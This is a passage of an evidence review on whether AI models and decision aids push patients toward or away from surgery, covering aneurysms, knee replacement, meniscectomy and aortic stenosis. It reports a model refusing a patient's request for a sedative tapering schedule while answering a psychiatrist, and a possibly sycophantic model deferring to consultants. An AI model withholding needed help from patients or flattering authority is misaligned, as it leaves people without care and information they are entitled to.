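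The review was also one-sided because the researchers looked for reasons against treatment missing from the prompts only where all three models recommended treatment and the team did not. If they had searched the other records as thoroughly, they might also have found missing reasons to treat. They did not add the missing facts to the ten prompts and ask the models again, which would have been a better test. Even if every model had then changed its answer in all ten cases, Gemini would still have recommended treatment for six patients whom the team observed, ChatGPT for four and Claude for two.

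None of the models gave a non-committal answer to any of the clinician's 67 summaries. A careful specialist would ask about the patient's other illnesses before recommending brain surgery if the summary left them out. The prompt may have discouraged the models from asking, because it required them to choose between treatment and observation.

Missing information is likely to bias a chatbot toward recommending treatment. Many reasons to treat an aneurysm, such as its size, shape and growth, appear in the scan report, which a patient asking for advice will probably copy into the conversation. Reasons to wait, such as a weak heart, a bad reaction to an earlier procedure, or a previous decision by specialists to leave the aneurysm alone, are more often scattered through years of records. A patient may not think to mention them, and one with dementia may not be able to. The information missing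 from the prompt explains the models' advice, but a patient who followed that advice could still be harmed.

### Whether the team was right

In all of these comparisons, the team's decision counts as the correct answer. Narayan and colleagues defend this by saying that the specialists considered the major studies of rupture risk as well as the individual patient. The worked example shows that the low yearly risk does support caution.

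Still, other specialists might have treated more of these patients. The Monash team chose observation for 73%, while Narayan and colleagues give a typical range of 38% to 70% elsewhere. *Survey of European neurosurgeons' management of unruptured intracranial aneurysms* says that no high-grade guidelines exist for this decision, and even well-informed specialists differ over which risk factors matter most. Local "house rules" may influence the decision more than evidence does.

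A published scoring system, the Unruptured Intracranial Aneurysm Treatment Score (UIATS), also favoured treatment more than the team did. Among the 40 patients with a clear score in Narayan and colleagues' study, UIATS recommended treatment for 21 and the team recommended it for 13. The score did not clearly favour observation for any of the ten patients in the table. Gemini and ChatGPT may have given the published risk factors about as much weight as the score does.

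The researchers call the models' tendency to recommend treatment "over-treatment", but they did not follow the patients to see who had a rupture or a complication. Their results show that two models would have treated more people than one cautious team did. It is unknown whether treatment would have left these additional patients worse off, although it probably would have for those with severe heart disease or dementia.

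### A different result in Freiburg

An earlier German study found that chatbots recommended treatment about as often as specialists did. *Comparative Analysis of AI Models in Predicting Treatment Strategies* (Overstijns, Nazeeruddin and colleagues, 2025) used the records of all 57 patients with a clear decision from the specialist board at Freiburg's university hospital in 2023. The board had recommended treatment for 31 of them (54%). ChatGPT-4 recommended it for 58%, ChatGPT-3.5 for 61%, Claude 2.1 for 53% and AtlasGPT, a model for neurosurgeons, for 49%. The differences from the board were not statistically significant.

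ChatGPT-4 made the same choice as the Freiburg board for 89% of patients, and the other models did so for 70% to 82%. ChatGPT-4's result is much more impressive than the Monash figures, because always recommending treatment would have matched the Freiburg board for only 54% of patients.

The Freiburg prompts included more of the reasons to wait than the Monash prompts did. They stated whether the patient had other severe illnesses and gave a standard score of fitness for surgery, UIATS, and two scores for the risk of rupture and growth. Overstijns and colleagues report that severe illness made ChatGPT-4 much less likely to recommend treatment, but elsewhere they say the same analysis measured agreement with the board. If the first description is right, it supports the view that missing information partly caused the lean toward treatment at Monash.

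There are other possible explanations. The Freiburg board treated twice as large a share of its patients as Monash did, so a model that always recommended treating about half of all aneurysms would look balanced in Freiburg and aggressive at Monash. Gemini would have treated 48% of the Monash patients, which fits this explanation. The Freiburg study also used much older models, queried in October 2024. Only a study that tested the same model on the same patients, with and without their other illnesses mentioned, could separate these causes.

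The Freiburg models did lean towards doing more in one respect, by suggesting earlier follow-up scans for patients under observation. The board wanted the next scan after 13.4 months on average. ChatGPT-3.5 always suggested 12 months, while AtlasGPT averaged 10.8, ChatGPT-4 10.0 and Claude 7.7. Earlier scans might catch a growing aneurysm sooner, but they cost money, cause worry and may expose patients to more radiation. Overstijns and colleagues warn of over-surveillance.

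### Questions that assume an operation

Some tests in other fields do seem to show a strong lean towards action. Emmerson, Hillier-Smith and Malhas (2025), in *A Retrospective Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and the Orthopaedic Multi-disciplinary Team*, gave GPT-4o the details of 105 patients with a broken hip at an English hospital. The hospital's team had decided against operating on five of them, and on two patients in a second group of 30. GPT-4o did not advise against an operation for any patient in either group.

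But the researchers had asked "what operation should they have" and told ChatGPT to answer with the name of the recommended surgery, which left little room for it to answer "no operation". They had also told it to follow national guidance, which recommends a partial or total hip replacement for this fracture. ChatGPT recommended only those two operations. It never suggested fixing the bone with screws, which the team had chosen for eight of the 105 patients.

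For the 35 patients on whom ChatGPT and the team had disagreed, Emmerson and colleagues then told ChatGPT what the consultants had decided and why, and asked whether it would change its recommendation. It adopted the consultants' choice for 32 of them, including four of the five patients whom the consultants had advised against surgery. So ChatGPT could recommend against operating on a hip once someone had mentioned that option.

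This could be sycophancy or a sensible response to new information, since the consultants' reasons included facts missing from the first prompt, such as a patient being at the end of life. To find out which, the researchers would have had to test whether ChatGPT also accepted invented bad advice from consultants. The improvement did not carry over to the second group of patients, where agreement was again poor.

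*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) reports that GPT-4o leaned heavily towards action in a non-medical task, advising on which university students needed help from a tutor or adviser. By the study's reference rules, 70.1% of the students needed nothing at one point in the term, but GPT-4o recommended an intervention for 73.5%. An unnecessary meeting with an adviser does far less harm than unnecessary brain surgery, so the same model might be more careful about an operation.

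Tests in which either surgery or no surgery can be the right answer give mixed results. *AI in Hand Surgery* tested two early models, ChatGPT and Gemini, on descriptions of 68 hand injuries, each presented twice. Surgery was the right choice in 98 of the 136 cases. ChatGPT recommended it in 108 cases, including 12 that didn't need it, and missed two that did. Gemini recommended it in 89 cases, including two that didn't need it, and missed 11 that did.

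A test in spine surgery used 90 patient descriptions based on published case reports. *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery*, a review, reports agreement (kappa) of 0.42 for ChatGPT-5 Pro and 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on whether the patient needed surgery. Agreement on which operation to do was much lower, at 0.15 and 0.25 respectively. According to Becker's *Spine triage and LLMs*, the researchers concluded that models may be able to sort surgical from non-surgical patients but that experts should choose the procedure. Neither summary states whether the models recommended surgery too often or too rarely, so the test is not evidence of bias in either direction.

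The same review also describes the opposite tendency, in which GPT-4 recommended spinal cord stimulation for 46.2% of 93 adults whom doctors were considering for it, while a multidisciplinary team recommended it for 91.4%. In this procedure, a surgeon implants electrodes to relieve chronic pain.

### Tests that find a preference for inaction

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people on moral dilemmas. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes 22 dilemmas in the first experiment and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than the people did.

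In a second experiment, Cheung and colleagues also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency people did not show. The models' advice could therefore change with the phrasing of the question even when the physical action stayed the same. Such a model will appear to favour inaction if asked "Should I act?" and action if asked "Should I refrain?"

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test to measure the preference for inaction itself. They wrote each of 218 dilemmas in two versions. In one, something will happen only if a person starts it, and in the other it will happen unless the person stops it. One of their illustrations is a model that would let surgery go ahead if it was already on the schedule, but would not arrange the same surgery for the same patient if it wasn't. Applied to an aneurysm, the possible pairs of answers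 are:

| "Should I arrange the operation?" | "Should I cancel the operation I have booked?" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistently for the operation |
| No | Yes | Consistently for waiting |
| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |

Gemini 2.0 Flash showed omission bias in 6% of dilemmas, the lowest rate of any model, but it also had the most action bias, at 23%. Gemma 3 12B, a small model that anyone can download, had the most omission bias, at 55%. In each of three model families, the larger version had less omission bias than the smaller one. When Lee and colleagues prompted the models to reason or to state a moral principle before answering, omission bias fell on average, but action bias rose.

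These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions. The researchers kept only dilemmas on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played followers of five schools of moral philosophy. Omission bias averaged about 30% in the dilemmas they kept and 12% in those they discarded. The main results also come from fairly old or small models, and most of the dilemmas are not medical.

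Omission bias favours whatever will happen if nobody changes the current plan, so it is also different from a preference for conservative management. It favours waiting if no operation is planned, but it would favour going ahead with brain surgery for a patient already on next month's operating list.

Two medical studies report many omissions in another sense, that of leaving out something useful, such as a test or a follow-up visit. A model could omit both and still recommend an operation the patient did not need. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated thousands of possible actions in response to real requests for a specialist's advice. Across 20 notable models and four medical AI tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. The researchers also calculated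 that doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, so a model that always advised waiting would have done worse than any they tested.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) examines what models withhold from patients. It includes 22 pairs of prompts in which a patient and a doctor ask about much the same case. In one pair, the patient has ten days of a sedative left, cannot find anyone to prescribe more, and knows that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded replies to the patient, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose, but it gave one every time when the question appeared to come from a psychiatrist.

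On average, five models left out more information when replying to patients than to doctors, by 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The size of this gap depends on the grader. Claude graded the main results, including its own replies, for which it found a gap of 0.65. A second grader, Gemini 3 Flash, found an average gap of 0.22, and 0.06 for Claude's replies. Gringras also chose cases where safety training was likely to conflict with good care. The study is reasonable evidence that some models withhold information from patients, but it did not test whether they prefer waiting to treatment.

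### How both results can be true

A cautious model that sends people elsewhere can look biased towards action in one study and towards inaction in another. Suppose it tells a worried patient to go to an emergency department and gives no further help. *Sense and Sensitivity* would record unnecessary care if the patient could have managed at home, while IatroBench would record an omission if the patient needed instructions and could not get to a doctor.

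The form of the question also matters. Asking which operation to perform rules out waiting, while in a yes-or-no question about whether to act, "no" favours inaction. The aneurysm studies named both options, and the leans there were smaller and differed between models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgements. They argue that earlier conclusions about such judgements do not hold up.

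The evidence so far shows that some language models lean towards or away from procedures under some prompts, but not that language models in general lean either way. A hospital would therefore have to test the exact model and wording it planned to use. Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking models three questions about each aneurysm patient: whether to arrange treatment, whether to cancel treatment already booked, and whether treatment or observation is better. They would also need to include the patient's other illnesses and earlier scans in only some of the prompts.

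A patient can try a rough version of this at home by asking in one conversation whether to have the aneurysm treated, and in a new one whether to cancel a treatment already booked. It helps to include other illnesses, previous treatments and the dates and results of earlier scans in both. If the model advises against both or in favour of both, its answer depends on the wording and the patient should disregard it. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since ChatGPT at Monash was consistent but recommended treatment more readily than the specialists who had the full records.

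## Knee replacement: decision aids and what patients choose

In knee osteoarthritis, the cartilage that lets the joint move smoothly wears away, making the knee painful and stiff. Patients usually start with exercise, weight loss, painkillers or injections. If these don't help enough, a surgeon can replace the worn surfaces with metal and plastic, an operation called total knee replacement. A worn knee isn't life-threatening the way an aneurysm can be, so the choice depends mostly on how much the pain bothers the patient and what the patient would put up with to relieve it.

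Most people improve a lot after knee replacement, but about 20% get no worthwhile benefit, according to Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*. Recovery takes at least three to six months, and a few patients have a serious complication, such as an infected joint or a blood clot in the lung. As with a hernia repair, patients can delay the operation but can't undo it, though those who wait live with the pain. Two patients with identical X-rays could have good reasons to choose differently, for example if one is a retired hillwalker and the other is a roofer who would earn nothing while recovering.

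### Predicting one patient's result

Joint Insights, an AI-enabled decision aid from the American company OM1, has three parts. The first explains osteoarthritis and its treatments. In the second, patients report how much lasting pain relief they want, whether they are ready to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. The third predicts how each patient would do after a knee replacement.

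The prediction model was trained on the records of more than 700,000 Americans who had the operation. It estimates a patient's chances of a noticeable improvement and of a serious complication from their age, sex, weight, smoking, other illnesses, X-ray grade, mental health, recent hospital visits and answers to a questionnaire about the knee. On patients outside the training data, its AUC was 0.77 for improvement and 0.72 for complications, so it ranks patients moderately well on both.

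Jayakumar and colleagues call the result a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the patient on which doctors can try out a treatment. The term overstates what the model does, because it simulates only one of the two choices. Everyone in its training data had surgery, so it cannot estimate how the same patient would do with exercise and painkillers, or how much more or less surgery would help.

### Two trials in Austin

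*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reported the first randomised trial of this aid, at a clinic in Austin, Texas. All the patients had advanced osteoarthritis and were fit for a knee replacement. One group used the whole aid and then went through their personal reports with the surgeon. The other group received only the educational part. The 2025 trial repeated the comparison at the same university with more patients.

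| | 2021, full aid | 2021, education only | 2025, full aid | 2025, education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 69 | 60 | 101 | 100 |
| Decision quality (0–100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Had a knee replacement | 16 (23%) | 7 (12%) | 25 (25%) | 15 (15%) |
| Knee score at last follow-up (0–100) | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |

Patients reported better decision quality with the full aid in both trials, but the score comes from only five questions about the consultation, such as whether the surgeon offered a choice, discussed the pros and cons of each treatment and asked what the patient wanted. A surgeon who has to go through a report on these subjects will almost inevitably score well. The trials also can't show how much the AI contributed, because no group answered the preference questions without also receiving a prediction.

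Two other results from the 2025 trial are more persuasive. Patients who used the full aid were more likely to get the treatment they had said they wanted (91% versus 76%) and regretted their decision less after six to nine months (18 versus 27 on a 100-point scale).

The difference in knee scores is hard to believe. It was about 3 points after three months in the 2025 trial but 22 points at the last follow-up. Surgery can't explain the 22 points, because only ten more patients per 100 had the operation and each would have had to gain more than 200 points on a 100-point scale. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to stick to their treatment. But the patients knew which group they were in and rated their own knees, which could have exaggerated the difference.

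In both trials, more patients had surgery with the full aid than without it, though neither difference was statistically significant. Across the two trials, 41 of 170 patients had a knee replacement with the full aid and 22 of 160 without it. The difference is about 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 19, so chance is not a very good explanation for the combined result. Insurance may partly explain the difference in the first trial, where 36% of patients with the full aid had commercial cover, compared with 15% of the others. In the second trial, the number of patients who said they wanted surgery differed by only five (24 and 19), so the aid may have worked partly by helping people who already wanted the operation to get it.

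The aid could also have persuaded some patients by showing them a personal chance of success for surgery but not for the alternative. Nobody has tested that explanation. Jayakumar and colleagues point out that many decision aids lack an explicit option to wait and see, and say doctors should not use aids to push patients towards either choice.

### From a prediction to a recommendation

To turn a prediction into advice, someone has to combine it with what the patient wants. Let *s* be the chance of a worthwhile improvement with surgery and *u* the chance without it over the same period. Count that improvement as 1 unit of benefit. Let *c* be the chance of a serious complication, *w* how many times as bad it would be as the improvement is good, and *r* the burden of the operation and recovery in the same units. Surgery now is the better choice if

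*s* − *u* > *cw* + *r*.

Suppose 80% of patients like the hillwalker and the roofer improve with surgery and 30% improve without it, so the left side is 0.50. Both have a 2% risk of a complication, which they consider five times as bad as the improvement is good, so *cw* is 0.10. The hillwalker has plenty of time to recover and puts *r* at 0.10. The right side is then 0.20, and surgery is clearly better. The roofer puts *r* at 0.45 because of the lost income, which makes the right side 0.55, so waiting is better. The roofer's answer could change after retirement, or if the knee gets much worse.

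The aid supplies *s* and *c*, and only the patient can supply *w* and *r*, but *u* is still missing. If *u* were 0.60, meaning that 60% of such patients improved without surgery, the left side would fall to 0.20 and even the hillwalker would have no reason to prefer an operation.

The Austin clinic's results show how uncertain *u* is. In the 2025 trial, 72 patients with the full aid improved by more than 15 points on the knee score, but only 25 had surgery, so at least 47 of the 76 who did not have surgery must have improved that much. In the education-only group, fewer than half of the patients without surgery did. The two groups were similar and attended the same clinic, which offered physiotherapy, dietary advice and psychological support. A patient elsewhere might have none of these.

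Preference questions in decision aids also need careful design. Joint Insights uses scales with surgery at one end and non-surgical treatment at the other, so a strong wish for lasting pain relief counts towards surgery. That makes sense only if surgery relieves the pain better than non-surgical treatment.

### Decision aids without AI

Researchers have tested ordinary decision aids, such as booklets, videos and websites, far more thoroughly than AI versions. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) combined 209 randomised trials, which covered 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, although the evidence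 was less certain. They did not regret their decisions any less, which is a reason for caution about the lower regret in Austin.

Many people expected decision aids to reduce surgery as well. The 2014 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* supported them, reporting that aids cut the number of people choosing major elective surgery by 21% across 15 studies. Later evidence does not bear this out. Cheng, Bansback and colleagues (2023), in *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, pooled 42 trials that recorded the patients' choices. With an aid, 46.7% chose the more invasive option, compared with 47.9% without one. Results for some of the decisions were:

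| Decision | Trials | Change in uptake with an aid (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All elective surgery | 42 | 3% lower (10% lower to 4% higher) |
| Lower back surgery | 2 | 30% lower (51% lower to 1% higher) |
| Hip or knee replacement | 6 | 1% higher (11% lower to 15% higher) |
| Removal of breasts, ovaries or womb | 5 | 12% higher (1% to 24% higher) |

The increase in the last row is weak evidence, because the differences between types of surgery could be due to chance. The row also combines preventive operations with hysterectomies for heavy periods, which are very different decisions.

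The best-known evidence that decision aids reduce joint surgery comes from Group Health, which insured and treated patients in Washington State. David Arterburn and colleagues reported in 2012 that after Group Health introduced video decision aids, patients had 26% fewer hip replacements and 38% fewer knee replacements over six months. The study compared these patients with earlier ones and was not a randomised trial, so other changes at Group Health could have contributed. Six months is also too short to tell whether patients had decided against surgery or only postponed it. *Current Status and Future Prospects for Shared Decision Making*, a review of knee replacement, found two studies in which surgery fell by between 14% and 38%, and a third, by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, with no significant change.

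Decision aids can also increase surgery among people who have been getting too little of it. Black Americans with knee osteoarthritis have knee replacements less often than white Americans. Said Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 336 Black patients to a video decision aid or a booklet, and about 15% of those who saw the video had a knee replacement within a year, compared with 8% of those given the booklet. If those patients had been missing an operation they would have wanted, the increase was an improvement. To judge a decision aid, a hospital therefore needs to know whether patients understood their options and got what they wanted, rather than whether the number of operations fell.

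Adding personal predictions to ordinary decision aids has not consistently improved them. Jayakumar and colleagues describe two trials in which Nick Bansback's team gave patients an online aid and their surgeons a report on each patient's likely outcome. In the first, patients made better decisions, mainly because they knew more. In the second, the aid made no clear difference to regret, satisfaction or quality of life. Bansback's team thought that patients and surgeons at a busy surgical clinic might have had too little time to use it. Many patients may also have mostly made up their minds before they got there.

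### An operation no better than a sham

Decision aids are designed for choices in which each option suits some patients. Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy, another common knee operation, does not meet that condition. The meniscus is a pad of cartilage between the bones of the knee, and in middle age it often frays and tears without any injury. The surgeon inserts a camera and small instruments through short cuts and trims away the torn part.

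The Finnish trial FIDELITY tested whether trimming a torn meniscus helps. *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy versus Sham Surgery for a Degenerative Meniscal Tear* (Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues, 2013) reported the first results for the trial's 146 patients, who were aged 35 to 65 and had had symptoms for more than three months that conservative treatment had not helped. As *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy for a Degenerative Meniscus Tear Is Not Cost Effective* explains, surgeons examined every knee with a camera, then trimmed the meniscus in one group and only pretended to in the other. Patients did not know which procedure they had received, so their expectations could not favour the real operation.

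HealthDay's *Partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years* (2026) gives the latest results, for 133 of the patients. Those who had the real operation did no better than the sham group on any of the three main measures of symptoms and function. Osteoarthritis had progressed in 81% of them, compared with 70% in the sham group, and 12% had gone on to have a knee replacement or an operation to realign the leg, compared with 4%.

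It is less certain that the operation does harm. The difference between 12% and 4% is about eight patients against three. *Knee Arthroscopic Surgery in Middle-Aged Patients With Meniscal Symptoms* (Sonesson, Springer and colleagues, 2024) reports a Swedish trial that compared exercise alone with exercise plus arthroscopy. After ten years, 67% of the patients in each group had osteoarthritis on X-ray. But only two-thirds of the surviving patients had the X-ray, and some in the surgery group had received only the camera examination, so this trial doesn't rule out harm either.

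A Dutch trial compared trimming surgery with physiotherapy in 321 patients. After five years, both groups had improved by a similar amount, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Of the 162 patients assigned to physiotherapy, 52 later chose surgery, but the FIDELITY results suggest that the trimming itself is unlikely to help patients who switch.

The results do not cover every torn meniscus. The British Association for Surgery of the Knee (BASK, 2026) accepts that surgeons should not offer the operation as a first treatment for degenerative tears. But it points out that FIDELITY excluded people with an injury or a locked knee and did not test stitching the meniscus back together. BASK also thinks trimming may help some patients if, after three to six months of physiotherapy, a loose flap still makes the knee catch or give way.

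Teppo Järvinen, one of the FIDELITY researchers, disputes part of this in *Arthroscopic Partial Meniscectomy Provided No Benefit Over Placebo Surgery*. He cites two randomised trials and a large cohort study in which trimming had no meaningful advantage over exercise, even when an injury caused the tear. That is a serious challenge to trimming such tears, but it isn't evidence against repairing them or operating on a knee that won't straighten.

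For an ordinary degenerative tear, *s* and *u* in the earlier formula are about equal, so the left side is about zero. No set of preferences can then justify the operation, because even a patient who badly wants pain relief will not get more of it from the trimming. A decision aid that asked this patient to weigh pain relief against surgical risk would mislead, however balanced its wording. Software should advise nearly all such patients against the operation, after checking for an injury, a locked knee and the other exceptions.

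Surgeons have been slow to reach the same conclusion. According to KFF Health News' *Knee Pain?*, the operation has become 90% less common in Finland. In the traditional American Medicare programme, the number of operations fell from about 169,000 in 2014 to 91,000 in 2024, and insurers can also refuse to pay for it. A joint statement by European and American orthopaedic societies recommends trying physiotherapy first but still endorses the operation because surgical and non-surgical treatment have comparable results. Comparable results are a reason to choose the non-surgical treatment.

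### Telling a language model what matters

Patients can also tell a language model their priorities and ask what they should do. A good adviser should shift its advice more for a stated preference than for the fear expressed in the aneurysm prompts, because a preference is a legitimate reason to change the advice.

Basu's 2026 experiment, in which models acknowledged patients' preferences but changed their ratings only modestly, also tested which preferences mattered. Basu added 12 statements, one at a time, to the cancer case and the heart case. The statements took both sides of six questions, such as whether the patient accepted risk, put quality of life before length of life, or worried about cost. The four models produced 104 answers, including those for the versions with no statement.

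Statements about risk and quality of life changed the ratings most, and statements about how much patients wanted to decide for themselves changed them least. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved in the expected direction every time, GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro's 62.5%. The paper gives the average shifts as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but its own figures work out to about 13% to 27%.

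It is hard to know whether those shifts were too small. If only one treatment is sensible, the patient's preferences should hardly change the recommendation, and Basu had no independent judgement of how much each statement should matter. Claude's and Gemini's ratings also started so low that they could fall by only one point for a patient who wanted less treatment.

Basu then tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering made it slightly less responsive. Having it score every treatment against those values or disclose its own leaning first helped a little, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. Neither case involved a knee. Repeating the experiment on knee replacement would be a better test, because preferences should matter a great deal in that decision.

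### Whether to recommend or only inform

Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, argue that AI should help patients compare their options but stay neutral between them. They say it should not guess what patients value from their age or background, or hide a value judgement in how it ranks treatments. They also warn against mistaking a prognosis for a treatment effect. The roofer and the hillwalker illustrate both points, because a model that used only their X-rays and predicted results would give them the same advice, which would be wrong for one of them.

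Patients may not welcome advice from software either. Koliou and colleagues cite a British experiment in which people read about a patient consenting to an operation. When AI had provided the information, 59.5% were satisfied with the exchange, compared with more than 93% when the same words came from a junior doctor or a surgeon.

One argument for recommendations is that information is not neutral either, because someone has to choose which outcomes to show. Joint Insights, for example, gives a personal forecast for surgery but not for exercise. Many patients also want more help than a list of probabilities. Jayakumar and colleagues note that about one in five patients remain unsure which treatment they prefer even after using a decision aid.

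If the software gives no recommendation, the patient will probably get one from the surgeon, and surgeons' recommendations differ. KFF Health News reports that Medicare patients have meniscus surgery far more often in the American South than in the Northeast. The orthopaedic researcher Robert Brophy, who thinks many patients benefit, describes practice as "all over the map". If software makes an explicit recommendation, others can at least check the assumptions behind it.

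Whether software gives a recommendation or only information should depend on the treatment effect. When good trials show that an operation does not help, as with trimming a degenerative tear, software that merely lists it as an option leaves out the most important fact. For knee replacement, the advice should be conditional. The software could tell the hillwalker that surgery looks better on the figures given, but that the answer would change if recovery were much harder to manage or if exercise worked better than assumed. It could add that the only downside of trying a good exercise programme first is a few more months with a painful knee.

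## Aortic stenosis: when new trials overturn advice to wait

Trials turned the advice on torn menisci against an operation that surgeons had long recommended. Recent trials have instead moved the advice on a narrowed heart valve from waiting towards earlier treatment.

The aortic valve opens at each heartbeat to let blood into the body's main artery, then closes to stop it flowing back. In aortic stenosis, the valve's flaps stiffen and the opening narrows, so the heart must pump harder. Patients may eventually become breathless, have chest pain or faint. Doctors judge the narrowing with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Blood flows faster through a narrower opening, and the stenosis usually counts as severe if the peak speed is 4 metres per second or more. The scan also shows the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each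 beat. A value below 50% suggests that the heart muscle is weakening.

No medicine reopens the valve. A surgeon can open the chest and sew in a new one, or a cardiologist can thread a folded valve up from the groin on a catheter and expand it inside the old one. The second procedure is called transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR, or TAVI in Europe).

### Waiting for symptoms

For decades, doctors monitored patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve and replaced it only when symptoms developed or the heart began to weaken. The 2020 American guideline still bases treatment mainly on those two signs, according to Guideline Central's *Valvular Heart Disease*. *Aortic Stenosis* (Paulus, 2026), a review for American family doctors, adds two criteria, the severity of the narrowing and how fast it is progressing.

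The rule to wait has a sensible basis, because a patient who feels well has no symptoms to relieve, and a new valve can wear out, cause blood clots or require drugs that cause bleeding. But *Early aortic valve intervention in asymptomatic severe aortic stenosis* reports that more than 30% of patients without symptoms develop them within a year of diagnosis. Scarring of the heart muscle can begin before symptoms do, and a new valve does not reverse it. Patients are also slow to report symptoms, with HMP Global Learning Network citing delays of up to 90 days even among people attending specialist valve clinics.

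### Four trials

Four randomised trials have compared early valve replacement with active surveillance in patients who had severe stenosis but no symptoms.

| Trial | Patients | Mean age | Early treatment | Main outcome | Early | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY | 145 | 64 | Surgery | Death from the operation or cardiovascular disease | 3% | 24% |
| AVATAR | 157 | 67 | Surgery | Death or a major cardiovascular event | 15% | 35% |
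| EVOLVED | 224 | 73 | Surgery (75%) or TAVR (25%) | Death or unplanned hospital stay for stenosis | No significant difference | |
| EARLY TAVR | 901 | 76 | TAVR | Death, stroke or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stay | 26.8% | 45.3% |

RECOVERY, a South Korean trial, has the strongest result and the longest follow-up, a median of 12 years. TCTMD's *Benefits of Early SAVR for Asymptomatic Aortic Stenosis Persist a Decade On* reports that 15% of the early-surgery group died of any cause, compared with 32% of the others. These patients were fairly young and had very severe stenosis, with blood crossing the valve at an average peak speed of about 5.1 metres per second. Some may also have had unrecognised symptoms. *Aortic Valve Interventions in Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis* reports that only those with vague complaints took an exercise test, which can reveal them, whereas all the AVATAR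 patients took one.

EVOLVED tested the argument about scarring most directly, because it enrolled only patients whose MRI scans showed scarred heart muscle. It found no clear benefit from early treatment, but it was a weak test. *Contemporary Management of Aortic Stenosis* notes that the researchers recruited 224 of a planned 356 patients, and that the early group waited a median of 152 days for the new valve. In RECOVERY, the median was 23 days.

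### What EARLY TAVR measured

EARLY TAVR is the largest of the four trials and the most relevant to older patients. It enrolled people aged 65 or over at low surgical risk, with an ejection fraction of at least 50%. About nine in ten took an exercise test to confirm that they had no symptoms. Over a median of 3.8 years, performing TAVR early halved the rate of the main outcome (hazard ratio 0.50, 95% interval 0.40 to 0.63), according to *A Contemporary Approach to the Management of Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis*.

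Nearly all of the difference came from hospital stays. The Hospitalist's *Early TAVR improved outcomes for elderly patients with asymptomatic severe AS* reports unplanned cardiovascular stays in 20.9% of patients with early TAVR and 41.7% with surveillance. Deaths were similar, at 8.4% and 9.2%.

The trial's definition of an unplanned hospital stay makes the gap between the groups hard to interpret. According to the critical review *Early Intervention vs Conservative Management in Severe Asymptomatic Aortic Stenosis*, the researchers counted a valve replacement within six months as an unplanned hospital stay for patients under surveillance, but did not count the planned procedure in the early group. There were 105 such replacements, and about 202 of the 446 patients under surveillance had a main-outcome event. If none of those 105 patients had otherwise had an event, the surveillance figure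 would fall from 45.3% to about 22%, below the early group's 26.8%. That assumption is extreme, since some of them would have had a stroke or an emergency admission. Still, the trial's headline result depends heavily on counting a replacement prompted by symptoms as a bad outcome, even though surveillance is supposed to lead to replacement when symptoms appear.

Patients also knew which group they were in. Those who know they still have a dangerously narrow valve may report slight breathlessness sooner, and their doctors may be quicker to act on it. *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation and Replacement* suggests this as a possible reason so many patients switched so early. Deaths and strokes are less subject to this bias, and the British Cardiovascular Society's *Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis* cites a meta-analysis that found fewer strokes with early treatment.

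The number of valve replacements is useful even to readers who distrust the main outcome. In the surveillance group, 87% eventually had a new valve, after a median of only 11 months. Being able to act later has little benefit when nearly everyone soon has the procedure anyway. But patients who waited had no more complications from the procedure than those treated early, so careful surveillance did not make the eventual replacement noticeably more dangerous.

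### How long the new valve lasts

Durability is the main worry for younger patients, who may outlive their first replacement valve and need another. The American College of Cardiology's *PARTNER 3* (2025) reports that catheter and surgical valves lasted about equally well over seven years in 1,000 low-risk patients with symptoms. Seven years of follow-up is reassuring for a patient aged 78 but much less so for one aged 60.

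However, early treatment uses up only as much valve life as the time the patient would otherwise have waited. For a typical patient in EARLY TAVR who switched, that was less than a year, and in RECOVERY about two years. The objection is stronger for people who could have waited much longer, and there may be many of them. In AVATAR, only 32% of the surveillance group had received a new valve when the first results came out. RECOVERY's 12 years of follow-up suggest that early surgery is worth the wear on the valve in very severe stenosis, but no trial has followed younger patients for that long after early TAVR.

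### The 2025 guideline

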